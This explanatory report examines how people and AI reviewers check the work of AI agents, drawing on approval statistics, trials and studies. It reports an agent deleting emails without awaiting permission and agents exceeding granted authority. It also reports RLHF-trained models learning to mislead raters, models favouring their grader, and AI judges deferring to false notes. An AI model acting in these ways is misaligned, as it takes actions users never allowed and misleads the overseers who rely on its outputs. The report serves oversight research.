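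With code, reviewers can look at tests instead of a written account. Osmani describes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* a shift from people checking code themselves to relying on evidence the agent produces, such as passed tests and screenshots. But Clark (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research* that people increasingly use AI to write the tests too. Suppose a shop wants a discount for orders over €100, and the AI takes this to mean €100 or more. If the same AI writes a test to check that an order of exactly €100 gets the discount, the code will pass and the reviewer will see no sign of the mistake.

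#### When there is more work than anyone can read

The time needed for review also grows as systems take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. Checking a 27-hour task by redoing it would take a skilled reviewer most of a working week.

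*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises the AI company Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half of their working week. If checking an hour of an agent's work took ten minutes, checking six hours of it would take the employee a full hour, leaving no time for anything else. Fortin's account comes from a company that sells software for managing agents, but the figures are Anthropic's.

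### What people do when an agent asks for permission

The best data on approval of agents' actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users approved 93% of these requests. By August, the company was reporting 97%.

Like other override rates, these figures do not show how many dangerous commands users missed. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers to do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The same commands also went through an automated check, in which a separate AI model decides whether to block a command. The figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) imply the following split.

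| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have caught 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

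Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is more direct evidence of growing deference than the aviation and medical studies provide, though it covers a single session. Part of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since people who click through quickly get there sooner.

The testers may have been less careful than ordinary programmers because the code was not theirs and mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with the automated check. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure the testers' false override rate.

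In March, Anthropic had published both rates for an earlier version of the automated check. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such actions, the 17% could be off by about ten percentage points either way. A check that catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones reduces the number of errors only if more than about one action in 200 is dangerous. The check can still be worthwhile when dangerous actions are much rarer than that, because a wrongful block usually just makes Claude try another way, while a missed dangerous action may delete someone's work.

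Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions, using a model to grade severity. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes actions themselves, such as changes to a live system.

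Users looked much harder at plans than at commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude proposed and 3% of individual requests. This does not show that they caught more errors in plans, since a user may reject a good plan because they want something else. Still, people can judge a plan against their own aims. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the rival programming tool Cursor, also warn in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

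#### How approval changes with experience

Experienced users often stop approving each step. An Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code take every action without their approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes this as a sign that experienced users watch for unusual behaviour instead of checking every action.

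That is plausible, but someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, so the higher figure does not prove closer attention. The study also does not show whether the interruptions prevented mistakes. The experienced users may also have trusted the tool from the start.

The approval figures also leave out actions that users have exempted from review. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

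#### Influence before the final approval

An agent can affect a decision well before anyone approves the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour when a choice came up, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. With two options, people who ignored the agent should match it about half the time.

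These choices often had more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily accepting mistakes, and neither were the participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment. An analyst may sign off on the final report in good faith without noticing how many of its choices the agent made.

#### Agents that do not wait for approval

Approval also fails if the agent acts before receiving it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and then wait for permission. The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, which was much larger, the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory, and the agent began deleting emails.

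One incident is not enough to tell how common this is, but the same article reports tests by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of runs. Reviewers cannot catch actions that agents never submit for review, so it is safer to have separate software hold an action until the person answers than to rely on the agent to follow an instruction to wait.

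### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Human approval also shapes how AI systems behave later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get high ratings. If raters cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, training rewards the model for both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. Training with human feedback made the models' answers more convincing but no more accurate. People were then more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had set out to train the models to deceive.

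Those models were small and are long out of date, and the time limits made checking harder. Later evidence is less direct. Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. This supports the idea that training can teach a model to please whoever scores it, but the study did not test whether people were fooled. Epoch's researchers thought the repeated training runs in their test were probably also an attempt by the model to raise its score without doing the task, though they could not rule out that the model was confused.

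The claim that today's models are harder to check because of how developers trained them is therefore inferred rather than measured. But the 2024 experiment is a good reason not to assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors when a new model replaces an old one.

### AI critics that help reviewers

AI can also make reviewers better. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code. It found more bugs than OpenAI's paid code reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

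Scientific conferences have since tried similar help on a much larger scale. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) discusses a trial covering more than 20,000 reviews at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. An AI gave reviewers feedback on their drafts, and 27% of those who received it changed their reviews. This shows that reviewers took the feedback seriously, but not that the changes improved their reviews.

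At another conference, AAAI 2026, survey participants preferred AI-written reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and dwell on minor problems. These findings support using AI as a critic, whose objections a person can check one by one, more strongly than they support letting it decide which papers to accept.

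### Proofs that a machine can check

In some fields, a mechanical check can replace most of the reviewer's judgment. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks that every step follows from the ones before. In principle, a reviewer can then accept a thousand-page proof without understanding it or trusting the AI that wrote it, however capable that AI is.

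A person still has to confirm that Lean checked the right statement. For example, if an AI accidentally writes a theorem about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept any conclusion about them because no such numbers exist. Lean's definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something else. The reviewer must read the theorem and its definitions carefully, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

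Few other kinds of work allow a check this strong. Software tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and no program can prove that an essay deserves an 8. Still, a measurable goal can make supervision easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Standard tests, rather than a person's opinion, determined which methods worked. The best methods beat those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

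As with Lean, someone had to make sure the tests measured the right thing. A model could score better on a deception test without becoming more honest elsewhere, so the researchers also tried the best methods on a separate test, in longer conversations and on larger models. They contrast this with problems that lack a good measure, where people could miss an AI researcher's errors because their judgment is flawed.

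### Can an AI do the reviewing?

When people lack the time or ability to check an AI system's work, an organisation may have a second AI review it. An AI reviewer can open files, run code and query a database, so it does not have to rely on the first system's report. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this access makes the reviewer's verdict trustworthy.

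Four AI judges decided whether agents had completed tasks such as moving data or repairing software. They then judged the same work again with a note claiming that an expert had already screened it and reached the opposite of the judge's first verdict. When the first verdict was right, the false note made the judge change it in up to 40% of cases, depending on the judge and the type of task.

In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly to a new database, then failed the work because of the note. For the two Claude models in the study, between two thirds and three quarters of the harmful changes followed this pattern of finding the right answer and then deferring. This looks like what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias in people, though it is only an analogy. The Claude judges were also more likely to change a right verdict after longer investigations,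 though harder cases may explain some of that.

In a related test with one of the Claude judges, a note that made a confident claim had more effect than a tentative one, and an expert's opinion had more effect than another AI's. Asking the judge to check for a problem had much less effect than asserting that there was one. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

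Hiding earlier opinions from the AI judge, as blind second scoring does with human markers, would keep those opinions from swaying it but would also hide true warnings. Brown and colleagues tried simple ways of making the judges less suggestible. These reduced the harmful changes without eliminating them, and also prevented some helpful corrections.

AI reviewers can miss errors even when no note misleads them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Two openly available models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the claims. They also gave weak papers much higher scores than human reviewers did. Both models were well behind the best available in 2026, so newer systems would probably catch more. The study still shows why AI reviewers, like human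 ones, need to be tested with planted errors.

As with blind second scoring, adding more AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores for the same papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Agreement between two AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a person would agree with them.

The AI reviewers' scores were also easy to raise. When the researchers had an AI rewrite papers without improving the science, the scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. An author could do this openly, since many conferences allow AI to help with writing. A human reviewer who saw only the AI's higher score could not tell that the research was unchanged.
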